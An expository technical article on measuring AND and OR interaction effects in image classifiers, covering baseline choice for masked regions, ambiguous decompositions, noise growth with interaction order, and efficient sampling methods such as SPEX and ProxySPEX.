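Li and Zhang's note begins with exact reconstruction and then allows each output to shift slightly if this makes the effects sparser. They suggest a limit of 5% of the gap between the complete and fully masked scores. The 2026 preprint makes the error part of the problem from the start. It searches directly for the AND and OR effects with the smallest sum of absolute values, on condition that

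|h(x_T) − v(x_T)| ≤ ε for every masked state x_T

where h is the sum of the effects that x_T triggers. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 2% of the average gap between complete and fully masked scores. Apart from the size of the tolerance, this is the same problem as in the note with different unknowns. The basic split remains in use: *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) has the same γ terms and minimises the same kind of sum.

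A tolerance of 2% is negligible for any single output, but an AND effect of order 6 combines 64 outputs. If each output shifts by 2% of the gap in whichever direction changes the effect most, the effect changes by 128% of the gap, although the effects of smaller sets change too. The tolerance can therefore remove a real high-order effect as well as noise, and so change any count of the interactions that remain.

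### Equally good splits

Sometimes more than one set of effects has the smallest possible sum. The simplest example is a single part. For a set with one member, "all members are visible" and "at least one member is visible" mean the same thing, so a single-part effect of 2 can be listed as an AND, an OR or a mixture of both. This is harmless as long as the reader adds the two entries together.

Pairs are more of a problem because, for on-off variables,

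x_1 + x_2 = (x_1 AND x_2) + (x_1 OR x_2)

Here are two ways to describe the additive classifier:

| Description | Terms | Sum of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | eyes 2, nose 2, mouth 2 | 6 |
| With a pair | eyes AND nose 2, eyes OR nose 2, mouth 2 | 6 |

Both descriptions reproduce all eight scores with three terms and have the smallest possible sum, 6, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer either. A researcher who happened to obtain the second would report a strong conjunction of eyes and nose in a classifier where every part contributes independently. This could not happen with AND effects alone, because only one set of AND effects reproduces the scores.

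*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) even questions whether AND and OR are different interactions. It defines an interaction as the variation that single-variable effects cannot explain. Under that definition, the AND and the OR of two on-off variables each combine an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one variable is on, with different single-variable effects.

The Shapley values do not depend on the split, since they can be computed directly from the masked outputs. If the parts are revealed in random order, an OR-interaction adds its effect when its first member appears. Each member is equally likely to come first, so the effect is divided equally among them, as in an AND-interaction. The eyes, nose and mouth receive 2 points each under both descriptions in the table.

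Chen and colleagues found that the ambiguity is a practical problem. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, then ran the minimisation twice on the same input from different starting values of γ. Among the 100 strongest interactions from each run, only 21% overlapped. The figure may be different for images.

They attribute the disagreement to separate local minima with similar sums. But the sum of absolute effects is a convex function of the γ values, so every local minimum is also a global one. The two runs must therefore have either reached different, equally good splits, as in the table, or stopped before reaching the minimum. More computation would help only in the second case.

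Their remedy is to jointly analyse several networks trained for the same task. For each set of parts, the new objective mainly penalises the largest effect found in any of the networks, so once one network has a strong interaction, the others can have it with little added penalty. This makes the results agree more often, including for two classifiers of handwritten digits. But some of that agreement arises because the objective favours it, and the interactions reported for each network now depend partly on which others are analysed with it.

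For a single network, it would be more informative to report a range for each effect. The minimisation is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem, so a researcher can find the smallest sum and then calculate the lowest and highest values an effect takes among all the splits that reach that sum. In the previous section's face example, the AND effect of eyes, nose and mouth is between 1.2 and 1.3 in every such split, so it is large whichever split is chosen. The effect of the nose–mouth pair can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. In the additive classifier, the effect of the eyes–nose pair can be anywhere from 0 to 2, which is a third of the total score.

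## What a masked region is replaced with

Every interaction effect combines the model's outputs on partly hidden pictures. An image classifier accepts only complete pictures, so the experimenter has to replace each hidden part with something. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, treats the choice of replacement as one of three choices that define such a method. The other two are which behaviour of the model to examine, here usually the log odds, and how to summarise the influence of the inputs, here the subset formula.

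A perfect baseline would remove all the information the network gets from the masked region and add none. The common baselines all either leave some of that information in or add new information.

### The common replacements

The simplest baseline is zero, which turns a region black. But black is a colour like any other, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the zero baseline "often pathological" for images because black pixels are themselves features. A black patch over a dog's nose might even pass for a larger nose. Dark regions have the opposite problem. Painting a black pupil black changes nothing, so every set that contains the pupil gets an effect of exactly zero, however much the network relies on it. Black is a more natural choice for white handwritten digits on a black background, but even there it gives no effect to the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8. (Zero also doesn't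 always mean black. Many networks receive pictures after a step that subtracts the average colour, and a zero inserted after that step is the average colour.)

The mean baseline replaces a masked region with the average over many images. For ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, this average is a uniform grey picture, which resembles almost none of the photographs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which measures interactions in language models, argues that both the mean and zero can feed the network artificial information, such as grey or black dots. In a collection of aligned portraits, the mean can also leave information in, because the pixel-by-pixel average is a blurry face and a masked nose becomes a faint average nose.

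Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This removes fine detail but leaves the coarse pattern of light and colour. A blurred eye is still a dark spot where an eye belongs, which may be almost all a network needs to detect it.

The experimenter can also fill the hidden region from other photographs instead of with one colour, record the score for each, and use the average score as v(x_T). By linearity, each resulting effect is the average of the effects obtained using each photograph as the only baseline. The fillings bring in foreign objects and visible seams. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2021) illustrates this with five splices of a handwritten digit that fall outside the range of real digits. In aligned portraits, the fillings fit too well, because the hidden nose is replaced by another person's nose. The measurement then shows what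 this particular nose adds compared with an ordinary one, so a classifier that needs a nose, but can use anyone's, appears not to need one.

A generative model can fill the masked region with content that fits the rest of the picture. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* trains such a model to learn which content is likely given what is visible, so that the completed pictures look like real data. But the model may restore what the experimenter masked. Suppose a classifier uses only the eyes and returns 6 when it finds them. If the generative model paints a whole face around any visible part of one, the classifier returns 6 even when only the nose or mouth was left visible, and for every other combination except the fully masked picture. The calculation then gives a single OR-interaction of 6 between eyes, nose and mouth, although the classifier ignores noses and mouths.

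Taufiq, Bloebaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, make this objection in general terms, arguing that methods of this kind depend too much on the distribution of the data and so give misleading explanations. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) has an example with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. One attribution method selected entirely random pixels for removal, and another selected them in a more structured way. The diffusion model rebuilt an image with the same content in both cases, so a test meant to compare the two methods gave them identical scores.

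Zhang and colleagues mask photographs inside the network. Their image classifiers are convolutional networks, which compute a series of grids of features, each feature from a small window of the previous grid. The photograph passes through the first few layers intact. Zhang and colleagues then divide the resulting grid into 25 blocks, use ten of them as input variables, and mask a block by writing the same fixed vector into every position. The first layers therefore never process an artificial edge, but the later ones do, where the masked block borders real features. *Causal scrubbing*, which describes a way of testing hypotheses about the inner workings of networks, raises the related problem that overwriting activations with zero or the mean may give them values the network would never produce itself.

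Masking at this depth also doesn't remove all the information from a masked block, because features just outside the block depend partly on pixels inside it. In VGG-16, one of the networks in the study, each feature at the chosen layer depends on a window 14 pixels wide, so information from the outer 6 pixels of a 44-pixel-wide block can remain in the features of neighbouring blocks. In ResNet-34, the window is 59 pixels wide and a block is only 40, so if the blocks on both sides are unmasked, every pixel of a masked block still affects some feature outside it. Pixels near the edge of a window usually have little influence, however.

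### How a wrong baseline invents interactions

Ren and colleagues studied what an imperfect baseline does to the effects in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (2023). A function of two variables is enough to show the problem:

f(x_p, x_q) = w(x_p − δ_p)(x_q − δ_q)

Let the input be x = (3, 4) and let δ = (2, 3), so that the output is w × 1 × 1 = w. Setting either variable to its δ value, such as x_p = 2, makes the output zero whatever the other variable is, which is how a missing member of an AND should behave. With (2, 3) as the baseline, the function's only interaction is the pair, with an effect of w.

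With (1, 1) as the baseline, the four masked outputs are f(1, 1) = 2w, f(3, 1) = −2w, f(1, 4) = −w and f(3, 4) = w. Applying the subset formula to them gives the second row of this table.

| Baseline | Fully masked output | Effect of p | Effect of q | Effect of the pair | Shapley value of p | Shapley value of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | w | w/2 | w/2 |
| (1, 1) | 2w | −4w | −3w | 6w | −w | 0 |
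| (0, 0) | 6w | −9w | −8w | 12w | −3w | −2w |

Each row reconstructs the output exactly, because 2w − 4w − 3w + 6w = w and 6w − 9w − 8w + 12w = w. Exact reconstruction therefore does not show whether a baseline is misleading. If w is positive, the baseline (1, 1) makes variable p look harmful and variable q look irrelevant, although the two contribute equally to a positive output.

The same thing happens with products of any length. Let f be w times the product of (x_j − δ_j) over all the variables j in a set S, and let b_j be the baseline for variable j. The effect of a subset T of S is then

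I(T) = w × Π_{j ∈ T} (x_j − b_j) × Π_{j ∈ S∖T} (b_j − δ_j)

If variable j has the right baseline, b_j − δ_j is zero, which removes every subset that leaves j out. The remaining subsets contain all the correctly masked variables and any combination of the others. So if m baselines are wrong, one interaction can turn into as many as 2^m, as Ren and colleagues prove. (The count includes the empty set when all the baselines are wrong, as with the 2w in the table.) All the invented interactions have a lower order than the real one.

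Blurring can split one interaction into many if it weakens the evidence for a part without removing it. Suppose the conjunctive classifier's score is 6 × e × n × m, where e, n and m are the evidence for the eyes, nose and mouth, each equal to 1 when the part is sharp and 0.5 when it is blurred. The fully blurred face then scores 6/8 = 0.75. With one part sharp it scores 1.5, with two 3, and with all three 6. The subset formula gives 0.75 for each part, each pair and the triple. Removing the evidence completely would have given a single interaction of 6, but blurring gives seven interactions of 0.75 plus a fully masked score of 0.75, so the combination of eyes, nose and mouth looks no more important than the mouth on its own.

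In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a longer formula contains the term −1.98 x_6(x_4 − 0.94). With both inputs equal to 1, the term contributes about −0.12, so each variable should have a Shapley value of −0.06. The right baseline is zero for x_6 and 0.94 for x_4. Using zero for both splits the term into +1.86 for x_6 alone and −1.98 for the pair. The Shapley value of x_6 is then +0.87, which has the wrong sign and is more than ten times too large in magnitude.

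All of this assumes that there is a right baseline, and for a written formula the answer depends on how somebody wrote it. Multiplied out, the two-variable function is

f = w x_p x_q − 3w x_p − 2w x_q + 6w

At x = (3, 4), these four terms are 12w, −9w, −8w and 6w, the same as the effects in the last row of the table. Someone reading the expanded formula would therefore think that zero is the right baseline and that (2, 3) hides three real terms. The factorised formula is preferable because it is shorter, which was also the reason for choosing between AND and OR descriptions. A trained network has no written formula, so the "right" baseline can only mean the one that gives the shortest description.

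### Learning the baseline from the network

Ren and colleagues accept this consequence and define the best baseline values as those that leave the fewest interactions above a threshold. They search for these values by optimisation. Counting all the interactions at every step would take too long, so they penalise low-order effects instead, because wrong baselines turn one high-order interaction into many of lower order.

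The penalty can be computed without finding each effect separately, because when few parts are visible, revealing one more changes the output by a sum of low-order effects. The method therefore adjusts the baseline to make this change as small as possible. In the two-variable example, revealing x_p alone changes the output by −4w under the baseline (1, 1) and by 0 under (2, 3).

Ren and colleagues tested the method on 100 randomly generated formulas with inputs of 0 or 1, whose correct baselines they could work out. The method recovered 98.1% to 98.7% of these baselines, depending on the starting values and which of two versions of the penalty they used. On formulas from earlier work by Tsang and colleagues, it recovered 86.9% to 91.8% of the 61 baselines that could be worked out. A learned value counted as correct if it was within 0.5 of the answer, which is generous when the answer can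 only be 0 or 1. But starting from 0, 0.5 or 1 made little difference, so the high accuracy is not just due to starting near the answers.

In another test, on formulas built from additions, subtractions and multiplications, the learned baselines gave the correct Shapley value every time. Accuracy was 82.9% with zero, 72.6% with the mean and 66.0% with fillings conditioned on the visible inputs. The advantage was smaller on a decision tree built from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where accuracy was 96.8% with learned baselines and about 93% with zero or the mean.

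These tests show that the optimisation finds the baselines it looks for when a short formula exists. For real image networks nobody knows the answer, so Ren and colleagues measured how much interaction survives masking. They took 20 images from MNIST and 20 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, split them into 8 × 8 grids, masked some of the squares at random, and computed

R = average over images of (A_masked − A_noise) / A_original

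Here A is the sum of the absolute values of all the interaction effects in a picture. A_noise, measured on a picture of white noise, represents the interactions that even a meaningless picture has. R rises if the baseline fails to remove the original picture's interactions or triggers new ones, so a lower value is better.

Ren and colleagues describe R as large for all the standard baselines they tried: zero, the mean, blurring and fillings drawn from the conditional distribution. The conditional fillings did better than some of the others. The learned baselines did best, which is unsurprising because they were the only ones optimised to reduce interactions. R is mainly useful here for comparing baselines. Interactions among the squares that stay visible should survive, so even a perfect baseline would not necessarily bring R to zero. R also cannot distinguish old interactions that remain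 from new ones that the baseline adds, and the sample was only forty small pictures.

A more basic objection is that a baseline can have few interactions without being empty. If the baseline equals the picture itself, masking changes nothing and every interaction effect is zero. Ren and colleagues mostly avoid this by learning one baseline for many pictures at once, since it cannot equal them all. But the penalty still favours baselines that resemble the pictures. In a network that simply adds up its inputs, all the effects are of order 1, and the penalty applies to all of them as if they were errors. The median has the smallest total distance to a set of values, so the baseline that minimises the total size of these effects sets each input to its median over the pictures, which for aligned portraits gives a typical face.

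One of Ren and colleagues' experiments comes close to the extreme case. They used adversarial examples, pictures with a small added disturbance that misleads the network, as the initial baseline values. For a LeNet network trained on MNIST, the optimisation reduced the distance to the undisturbed picture from 2.33 to 0.43. On CIFAR-10 the distance fell only from 1.19 to 1.11. They present this as evidence that the method removes the high-order interactions behind the disturbance, and it may well be. But the MNIST result is nearly the original digit and still legible, so it can hardly represent a picture with its content missing.

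The number of interactions counted in a network therefore depends partly on how the baseline was chosen. If researchers choose the baseline that gives the fewest interactions and then report that there are few, some of that sparsity comes from their choice. The split between AND and OR and the tolerance for small errors, both described in the previous section, also reduce the number counted.

In the preprint by Zhang and colleagues, the baseline for VGG-16 is a fixed vector of 128 numbers, while masking combinations of ten input variables in each of 1,000 photographs gives about a million outputs. Tuning 128 numbers seems unlikely to turn a million irregular outputs into a few interactions per photograph, but it could make a moderately sparse result look sparser. A count made with a baseline set in advance would not have this problem.

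### Pictures unlike the training data

Even an ideal baseline value would produce odd pictures. Training photographs rarely, if ever, show a grey field containing one eye and a chin, and a network can behave erratically on pictures unlike its training data. Nine facial parts give 512 combinations of masked and unmasked parts, and only the one with nothing masked is an ordinary photograph.

Convolutional networks are especially prone to this problem because they cannot skip a region. They apply the same small filters everywhere, so they process a black rectangle, with its corners and sharp edges, just like the rest of the picture. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied how blacking out pixels biases tools for finding faults in models. It recommends vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares and process them as separate tokens. A transformer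 can drop the tokens for a hidden region, so nothing has to replace them.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows several partly masked pictures that vision transformers still classify correctly when they discard the hidden tokens. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, puts the same pictures into plausible but wrong classes. These examples show that a mask can change a network's answer even when the visible parts are enough to identify the object, but because they were selected, they cannot establish how often this happens.

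A network that reacts to the masks themselves has interactions that have nothing to do with the picture. Suppose the additive classifier, which gives 2 points for each facial part, also subtracts 1 point whenever the image contains a black rectangle. The complete face still scores 6. With two parts visible the score is 3, with one part 1, and with none −1. The subset formula gives 2 for each part, 0 for each pair, and 1 for the triple. The triple's effect is an artefact, because black rectangles are absent only when all the parts are visible, and the calculation cannot distinguish their absence from a conjunction of eyes, nose and mouth.

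Ren and colleagues' theorem describes the reverse error, in which a baseline that leaves information in the masked region replaces a high-order interaction with several lower-order ones. Here, a reaction to the mask itself can create a new interaction of the highest order. The learned baselines do little to prevent this, because their penalty applies to low orders. Counting interactions would not reveal the error either, since the classifier has only four.

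The output on the fully masked picture enters the formula for every set, so if that output alone is 1 too high, all 511 effects of the nine facial parts are wrong by 1. In *Back to the Baseline*, a ResNet50V2 network given only the baseline image still predicted a class with high confidence for some of the common baselines.

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) proposes layer masking, which is meant to give convolutional networks something like the transformer's ability to drop a region. The method runs the network only on the unmasked part of the picture. Before each convolution, it pads the border of the hidden area with neighbouring values, and it carries a copy of the mask from layer to layer to track what is hidden. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that this largely avoids the drawbacks of ordinary masking.

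Dropping tokens also has limits. It works neatly only when the hidden regions line up with the transformer's squares, and an annotated nose or cheek does not. A transformer that has always received all its tokens may also behave oddly when most are missing, though training can address this second problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that learned to predict hidden words from the rest of a text, so the token marking a hidden word came to represent "no information at this position". An image classifier could learn from partly hidden pictures in a similar way. But interactions measured on such a classifier, or on a vision transformer, are properties of that network, and most image networks in the interaction literature are ordinary convolutional ones.

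More generally, Taufiq and colleagues point out that the usual Shapley calculations depend on a model's behaviour outside its data distribution, which may be irrelevant in practice. The same applies to interaction effects, which are computed from the same masked pictures. Two networks could agree on every real photograph and still have different interactions, because they differ on pictures with grey holes in them. Taufiq and colleagues' method, ManifoldShap, evaluates the model only on inputs that resemble real data.

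Researchers can distinguish the additive classifier from the conjunctive one only by testing them on partial faces, so they can't answer the question without masked pictures. A reasonable middle position is that the difference matters to the extent that partial faces occur in life. Sunglasses, scarves and hands fairly often cover part of a face, but people don't normally see a nose alone on a grey background.

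Low-order AND effects are measured with everything else hidden, so they depend most on how the network responds to nearly blank pictures. The pictures used for low-order OR effects are much closer to ordinary photographs, because everything else stays visible.

### Comparing baselines in practice

*Back to the Baseline* measures how much masked pictures differ from real ones. It gradually replaces pictures with each of eleven baselines and records how unusual the results are for a ResNet50V2 network, measured by the distance to the nearest known example. Some baselines take the pictures much further from the data than others, so the paper proposes a baseline that depends on the model.

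*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines on two networks, and its results suggest that no single choice is best for every network. The baselines are used in integrated gradients, a method that scores single pixels by following the network's output along a path from the baseline to the picture. On a test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels, the colour of a constant baseline hardly mattered. Zero, one, the average colour and the median colour gave results within 0.003 of each other on each network. Replacing zero with random noise had a larger effect. On one quality score, where higher is better, it raised the result from 0.591 to 0.618 for EVA-02, a vision transformer, but lowered it from 0.489 to 0.455 for ResNet101, a convolutional network.

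Black and grey may still give different results for interactions. Those figures summarise scores for single pixels, and small differences between baselines can build up in a high-order interaction, as noise does.

One precaution is to repeat the measurement with more than one baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, does this in its deletion tests, because it is unclear which replacement values are neutral and a falling score may only mean that the picture has become unnatural. It also helps to compare the signs of interactions as well as their sizes. In the two-variable example, the effect of the pair is w, 6w or 12w under the three baselines in the table, but −3w under the baseline (4, 1), because 4 lies on the other side of the input value 3. An interaction that keeps its sign and rough size under black,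 grey and blur is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them, though it could still come from something they share, such as the outline of the masked region.

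## Running the measurement on photographs

Measuring the interactions in a photograph takes six steps. The example here comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measured interactions in four networks trained on ImageNet (VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50), using one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

1. Choose the input variables. Zhang and colleagues lay a 5 × 5 grid over the features from an early layer, after trimming the edges so that the grid divides evenly. The ten blocks with the highest average activation become the variables, and the other 15 blocks always stay visible.
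2. Choose the output score. Theirs is the log odds of the photograph's correct class.
3. Choose the baseline value. Theirs is the fixed vector described in the previous section.
4. Run the network on every masked state. Ten variables have 2^10 = 1,024 masked states, so 1,000 photographs take 1,024,000 runs per network.
5. Compute the interaction effects. The subset formula gives the AND effects. Zhang and colleagues instead fit AND and OR effects together, allowing a small error in each output.
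6. Apply a threshold. They count an interaction as salient if its absolute effect exceeds the allowed error, which is 2% of the average gap between the complete and fully masked scores.

When only AND effects are needed, a quick method for step 5 starts with a table of the 1,024 outputs. For the first variable, it takes each of the 512 entries where that variable is visible and subtracts the entry that differs only in hiding it. It then does the same for the second variable using the updated table, and so on. After ten passes, each entry is the interaction effect of its set (the entry for the empty set is still the fully masked output). This takes 5,120 subtractions, whereas writing out the formula for every set would involve about 59,000 terms.

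### Which parts become variables

A grid divides a picture without regard to its content. If a grid line cuts an eye in half, a network that needs the whole eye has an interaction of order 2, whereas the order would be 1 if the eye were annotated as a single region.

Large blocks have the opposite effect. In the earlier face example, the eyes alone score 0.2, the nose and mouth together also score 0.2, and the complete face scores 2.0. If the nose and mouth fall in the same block, the interaction between that block and the eyes is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.6. This is the sum of the original effects of eyes and nose (0.2), eyes and mouth (0.1), and all three (1.3), so a conjunction of three parts now looks like a pair. Merging variables can also make effects with opposite signs cancel out, so a coarse grid may hide interactions completely.

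Marking the parts by hand avoids these accidents. For a ResNet-50 trained to recognise eyeglasses, Zhang and colleagues marked the nine facial parts on 50 CelebA portraits. Each set then contains the same parts on every face, which they need to test whether interactions recur across images. But annotation takes work and suits only classes whose members share the same parts. It also assumes that the network divides a face as people do. The parts differ greatly in size too, since hair usually covers many more pixels than an eye.

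Choosing the most active blocks may favor a busy background over a smooth part of the object that matters more to the classification, because early layers respond mainly to edges and textures. The most active blocks can also differ between networks, so a comparison of two networks may cover different parts of the same photograph.

The 15 unselected blocks probably matter more. They are always visible, so the "fully masked" picture still shows 60% of the grid. If a photograph scores 8 when complete and 5 when its ten variables are masked, the interaction effects account for only the difference of 3.

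Leaving the unselected blocks visible also makes interactions look simpler than they are. If the mouth of the face in the worked example is in an unselected block, the eyes and nose have a measured joint effect of 1.5, and the result doesn't show that the classifier also needs the mouth. By the theorem on visible contexts from Ren and colleagues, each measured AND effect is the sum of 2^15 = 32,768 effects on the full grid, one for each combination of the 15 visible blocks. An interaction reported as order 2 could therefore involve as many as 17 blocks.

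On the other hand, a picture with 15 visible blocks is closer to an ordinary photograph than one with none. This choice doesn't affect the plain OR formula, because it keeps everything outside the set visible anyway.

Zhang and colleagues cover the whole grid in a separate test of how the average output changes as more blocks become visible. They merge neighbouring blocks into 12 pairs and leave one block single, giving 13 variables and 8,192 masked states. Counting interactions with these 13 variables would take only eight times as many runs as with ten and would remove the fixed context, but most of the variables would be twice as large.

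### Log odds, probability or logit

Parts with no joint effect on the log odds can still have a joint effect on the probability, as the additive classifier showed, and the sign of that effect can differ between photographs. Suppose two blocks each add 3 to the log odds of the correct class, whatever else is visible. The rest of the picture gives log odds of −4 in one photograph and 2 in another.

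| Visible blocks | First photograph: log odds | First photograph: probability | Second photograph: log odds | Second photograph: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Either one | −1 | 0.269 | 5 | 0.993 |
| Both | 2 | 0.881 | 8 | 1.000 |
| Effect of the pair | 0 | +0.36 | 0 | −0.11 |

The blocks have no joint effect on the log-odds in either photograph. On the probability scale, however, they seem to reinforce each other in the first photograph and partly replace each other in the second, because probability rises slowly near 0, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 1 as the log-odds increase. The sign of the joint effect on probability therefore depends on how confident the network already is, which depends on how much of the picture stays visible as context.

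Several studies of vision transformers, including *SVARM-IQ* (2024) and *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024), use probability, so comparing the signs of their interactions with those from Zhang and colleagues in Shanghai is risky. These studies also explain the class the network predicts for the complete picture, whereas Zhang and colleagues explain the correct class. On a misclassified photograph, explaining the predicted class shows what supports the mistake, while explaining the correct class shows what supports the right answer.

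Log odds can create interactions too. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the correct class always has a logit of 0 and two rival classes start at 0. One block raises the first rival's logit to 3, and another raises the second's to 3. The log odds of the correct class are −0.69 with neither block visible, −3.05 with either one, and −3.69 with both. The pair has an interaction effect of about +1.7, even though neither block changes the other's influence on any logit.

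Zhang and colleagues accept either the correct class's logit or its log odds as the output score. The logit avoids the artefact in this example, but it doesn't measure evidence for rival classes. If a block in a photograph of a cat raises only the "fox" logit, masking that block leaves the "cat" logit unchanged but raises the log odds of "cat".

### How errors grow with order

If the outputs have independent errors with variance σ², the error in an effect of order k has variance 2^k σ². Its standard deviation is 2^(k/2) σ, which is 2σ for a pair, 8σ at order 6 and 32σ at order 10. A typical error of 0.01 in the log odds, too small to matter for any single prediction, produces a typical error of 0.32 in the order-10 effect.

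The error here may come from rounding, from random fillings in the masked regions, or from small irregular responses to the shape of each mask. It does not mean that repeated runs disagree, since a trained network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same picture. Averaging over many random fillings reduces only the error they cause, and bringing the order-10 error down from 32σ to σ would take 1,024 fillings for every masked state. Repeating the run does not change the irregular responses to the masks. These responses may also not be independent, in which case the formula is only a rough guide.

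These errors can produce many false interactions. Suppose a network has no interactions among ten variables, but each output has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation one tenth of the threshold. At order 2, the resulting error in an effect has a standard deviation of 20% of the threshold, so an effect almost never passes by chance. At order 6, the standard deviation is 80% of the threshold, so about 44 of the 210 sets pass by chance. Across all orders, about 140 of the 1,023 AND effects would look salient, nearly all of them of order 5 or higher.

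The allowed error in step 5 reduces this problem, because the fit no longer has to reproduce every small irregularity. But it can also remove real high-order effects. A simple check would be to add a little noise to the outputs, repeat the calculation, and see which interactions remain.

The threshold also affects the count. Li and Zhang set it at 5% of the largest absolute effect in each image, whereas Zhang and colleagues use one value for all images. Suppose the average gap between complete and fully masked scores is 10, so that the common threshold is 0.2. If a photograph's largest effect is 0.4, Li and Zhang's threshold would be only 0.02, and an effect of 0.1 would be salient by their rule but not by the other. If the largest effect is 8, their threshold would be 0.4, and more interactions would pass the common one.

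### The cost of running every combination

Each extra variable doubles the number of runs. The times in this table are for one photograph and assume a network that processes 1,000 pictures per second.

| Variables | Masked states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 facial parts | 512 | half a second |
| 10 selected blocks | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 13 merged blocks | 8,192 | 8 seconds |
| 16 large patches | 65,536 | about 1 minute |
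| 25 blocks | 33,554,432 | over 9 hours |
| 196 patches | about 10^59 | about 3 × 10^48 years |

Vision transformers typically divide a picture into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels (*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, 2022), so the last row is not an extreme case.

In practice, an exhaustive measurement is limited to about 16 variables. *SVARM-IQ* uses a vision transformer with 144 patches and groups them into 9 or 16 larger ones, and *KernelSHAP-IQ* groups the patches of the same model into 16. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source package that calculates I(S) and about twenty related measures exactly from a complete table of outputs. It also provides the full tables for its test problems with up to 16 variables, so other researchers don't have to repeat the 65,536 runs.

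### Sampling and limiting the order

Running only a random sample of the masked states works well for averages, such as the Shapley value, but badly for a single high-order AND effect, which is a sum of outputs with alternating signs. If the outputs vary by about 1 point, sampling 100 of the 1,024 terms in an order-10 effect gives their average with an error of about 0.1 points. The effect is 1,024 times that average, so its error is about 100 points.

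The sampling methods in shapiq therefore estimate Shapley values and related interaction measures that average over many contexts. Muschalik and colleagues compared these methods on 100 test problems and found that the best one depended on the application. The most accurate methods for explaining single predictions fitted a weighted regression to the sampled outputs, but they lost accuracy when high-order interactions dominated.

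Measuring only low orders also reduces the number of runs. On a 25-block grid, 326 masked pictures are enough to calculate the AND effects of all single blocks and pairs exactly: one fully masked, 25 with one visible block and 300 with two. But these pictures are nearly blank, and they can't be used to measure conjunctions of three or more blocks.

Another approach is instead to show the model pictures with many different combinations of visible parts, then fit single and pair effects to its outputs. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) does this with FIxLIP, a method for models that score how well a picture matches a text. The variables are image patches and pieces of words. In one example, the strongest interaction is between the word "doll" and an image patch that reads "dollar", so the model may have found the right match for the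 wrong reason. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) builds on FIxLIP and also limits each interaction to two variables.

A fit like this has to squeeze higher-order effects into the lower-order terms. For the conjunctive classifier, the best fit using only single parts and pairs, with all eight masked states weighted equally, is

0.75 − 1.5(e + n + m) + 3(en + em + nm)

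The pairwise fit misses every score by 0.75. It assigns positive effects to three pairs and negative effects to three individual parts, although the classifier has only a three-part interaction. Yet the fit explains 86% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.86). A high R² for a pairwise model is therefore not evidence that the network uses only pairs.

Leaving out pairs as well can make the fit much worse. Muschalik and colleagues created artificial problems with a single interaction and tried to predict the outputs from Shapley values alone. They measured the fit with a version of R² that gives more weight to nearly complete and nearly empty combinations. It was 0.11 for an interaction of order 4 and −0.57 for order 8. A negative value means the predictions were worse than using the average output every time.

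### Searching for a few large terms

If only a few terms are large, it may be possible to find them without running every combination or limiting the order in advance. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) search for large Walsh terms, the terms described earlier that change sign each time another part in the set becomes visible. They call these terms Fourier coefficients.

SPEX starts with a structured group of 256 masks. Combining their outputs sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins, each holding the sum of its coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many of the large ones will be in a bin with no other large coefficient. To find out which set of variables such a coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 masks with certain variables switched between visible and hidden. The bin's value changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the switched variables, so each repetition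 shows whether that number is odd or even. SPEX chooses which variables to switch using an error-correcting code, of the kind used for sending messages over noisy channels, so it can still identify the set if a few of these results are wrong. It then subtracts the identified coefficient from the other bins where it appears, which may leave another large coefficient as the only one in its bin.

For 37 to 92 variables, the standard setting uses three separate ways of sorting into bins and 36 versions of each group of masks, which takes 3 × 256 × 36 = 27,648 runs. A picture with 25 blocks needs 21,504 runs instead of 33.5 million. With ten blocks, SPEX saves nothing, because all the masked states take only 1,024 runs. At this setting, SPEX starts to save runs at 15 variables.

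Kang and colleagues tried SPEX on a photograph of a dog with a basketball, divided into a 6 × 8 grid, with blurring as the baseline. The model was LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which gives text answers to questions about pictures, and the output score was the log probability of its original answer, "A dog playing with a basketball." Blocks showing the dog had positive interactions with blocks showing the ball, while different parts of the dog had negative interactions with each other. This fits the idea that the answer depends on both objects but not on every part of the dog. However, this was only one picture, and the more systematic tests used text. In those tests, R² on new random masks averaged 0.93 for film reviews of 32 to 63 words, but only 0.57 for question-answering passages of 32 to 63 sentences.

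*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. The method runs the network on random masks, trains a set of small decision trees to predict its outputs, and reads the Fourier coefficients from the trees. In the tests on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, there were 60 to 85 variables, each an image patch or a word. The largest setting takes 8 × n × log₂(n) masks for n variables, or about 2,800 to 4,400 runs. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the accuracy of the full fit.

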